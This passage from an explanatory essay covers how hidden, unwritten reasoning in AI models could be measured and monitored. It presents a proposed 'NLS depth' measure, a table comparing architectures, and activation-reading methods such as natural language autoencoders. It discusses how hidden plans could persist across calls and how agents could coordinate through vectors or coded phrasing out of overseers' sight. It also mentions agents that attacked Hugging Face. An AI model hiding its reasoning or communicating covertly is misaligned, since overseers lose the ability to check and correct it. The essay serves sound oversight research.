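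The evidence from Astra's abilities is inconclusive. In informal tests, OpenAI's models had to work through long chains of simple operations without writing anything down, and Astra managed about three times as many steps as any of the others. That is more than one would expect from doubling a model's depth, but better training could explain it. The tests' designer also had to rewrite the problems in an early version because Astra could sometimes predict the results without doing every step.

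### A measure that developers can apply before training

The argument over Astra would be easier to settle if developers reported depth in an agreed way. Redwood's researchers propose such a measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. NLS depth, short for natural-language-rooted node-separated depth, is opaque serial depth with fixed rules for what counts as a readable point:

- The model first learned to produce outputs at that point by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
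- Developers haven't added outputs without an understandable meaning. This rule excludes Coconut's vectors and the invented tokens of abstract chain of thought.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data, such as encoded activations.

The researchers also note that, under these rules, corrections during training must not flow back through a readable point as though its output were a set of adjustable numbers. Standard training meets this condition because choosing a single token blocks the flow. Continuous thoughts let the corrections through, so training shapes the vectors to be useful to later steps whether or not people can understand them.

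The measure also lets one gate combine any two 32-bit numbers in any way, so it counts fewer steps than Brown-Cohen and colleagues did. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, down from 4,490. Multiplying this figure gives a rough idea of how other designs would compare if someone built them at the same size:

| Design | Unread passes through the layers | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
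| Standard transformer | 1 | 1,950 |
| All layers looped four times | 4 | 7,700 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | 1,000 | 1.9 million |
| Full-bandwidth, one call of 5,000 tokens | 5,000 | 9.6 million |
| Saved activations, 200 ordinary calls | 200 | 380,000 |

No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, so the measure clearly separates the last three designs from current practice. It is less useful for judging how long a hidden plan could last. The agent with saved activations has a much lower NLS depth than the full-bandwidth model, but it is the only design here that could carry a thought from week 4 to week 11.

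A developer can calculate NLS depth before training a model, from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended use. Tests of monitorability or of capability without chain of thought need a finished model, and by then the developer has already paid to train it and has a strong reason to release it. A company that wants to keep its design secret could report its model's NLS depth as a multiple of a public model's.

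To make this possible, the rules ignore most of what happens in later training. Tokens still count as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned the chain of thought into gibberish, or penalties have taught the model to leave things out. Written memories and text summaries between calls add nothing to the depth, even if nobody reads them. A low figure means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that once had ordinary meanings, but the model may have since learned to use them differently.

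The measure can also give scores that are too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high largely because it repeats a small rescaling calculation many times in every layer. The calculation has no learned weights and handles only 16 numbers at a time, so it could hardly hold a hidden plan. The researchers treat this as a flaw in their definition.

Tracking depth alone would also miss work spread across a group of agents. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face exchanged vectors instead of written messages, a thousand of them could work together without leaving messages people could read, and without much more depth than one deep model working alone. The researchers therefore suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without text.

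### Reading the activations instead

People might not need a written plan if they could read the model's vectors. Looped models offer a fairly simple way to try this. A model trained to work with different numbers of loops must be able to produce a token after any loop, so an observer can decode its state after each one and see which word it would produce. Some researchers hope this requirement keeps the model's internal states close to something it could put into words.

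In an informal experiment with Ouro, the decoded token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could concentrate on the cases where it changed. But many of these changes affected only the wording, and even a change in substance, such as from "week 9" to "week 11", wouldn't explain why the model preferred the later date. A single word per loop also reveals much less than a sentence of written reasoning.

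Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce longer descriptions. One copy of the model learns to write a passage describing a vector, and another learns to rebuild the vector from that passage. If the rebuilt vector closely matches the original, the passage must contain most of the original vector's information.

But a close match doesn't prove that people can understand the passage. Training rewards the two copies for communicating with each other, so they could develop a code in which ordinary phrases have private meanings, much as the loan agents did with the tone of their summaries. The Redwood researchers consider a model that turns its vectors into text and back at every step. If the passages are long enough to preserve everything in the vectors, they argue, the system is equivalent to one that reasons in vectors, so its text doesn't count as readable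 under their rules.

Some vectors may be easier to read than that, as Engels and colleagues found with DiffusionGemma. But the Redwood researchers doubt that reading activations can fully replace reading a chain of thought, and they expect activation reading to become less effective as models grow. A model that reasons in vectors might follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that have no names.

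A description of a vector also differs from a plan file in that the agent never uses it. The next call has to work from the plan file's line "A to F done", so a false entry affects what the agent does, whereas an autoencoder's false description of a vector has no effect. To check a description, a researcher could edit it, rebuild the vector from the edited text, put that vector back into the model and see whether the agent's behavior changes as the edit would suggest.

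The number of vectors is another obstacle. An agent that makes 200 calls of 5,000 tokens each produces a million top-layer vectors, and the descriptions of them could easily be longer than everything the agent wrote. Another model would have to turn those descriptions into a schedule the finance manager could follow. The manager would then depend on that schedule, with no practical way to check it against the vectors.

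Reading activations seems more promising for narrower questions that are hard to answer from a plan file. If the billing agent writes that it chose a file format for speed, a researcher could check its activations for signs that it also considered who would be able to maintain the rules. This might reveal a motive the agent had no need to write down, even if the finance manager still needed the written plan to know what would happen in week 11.
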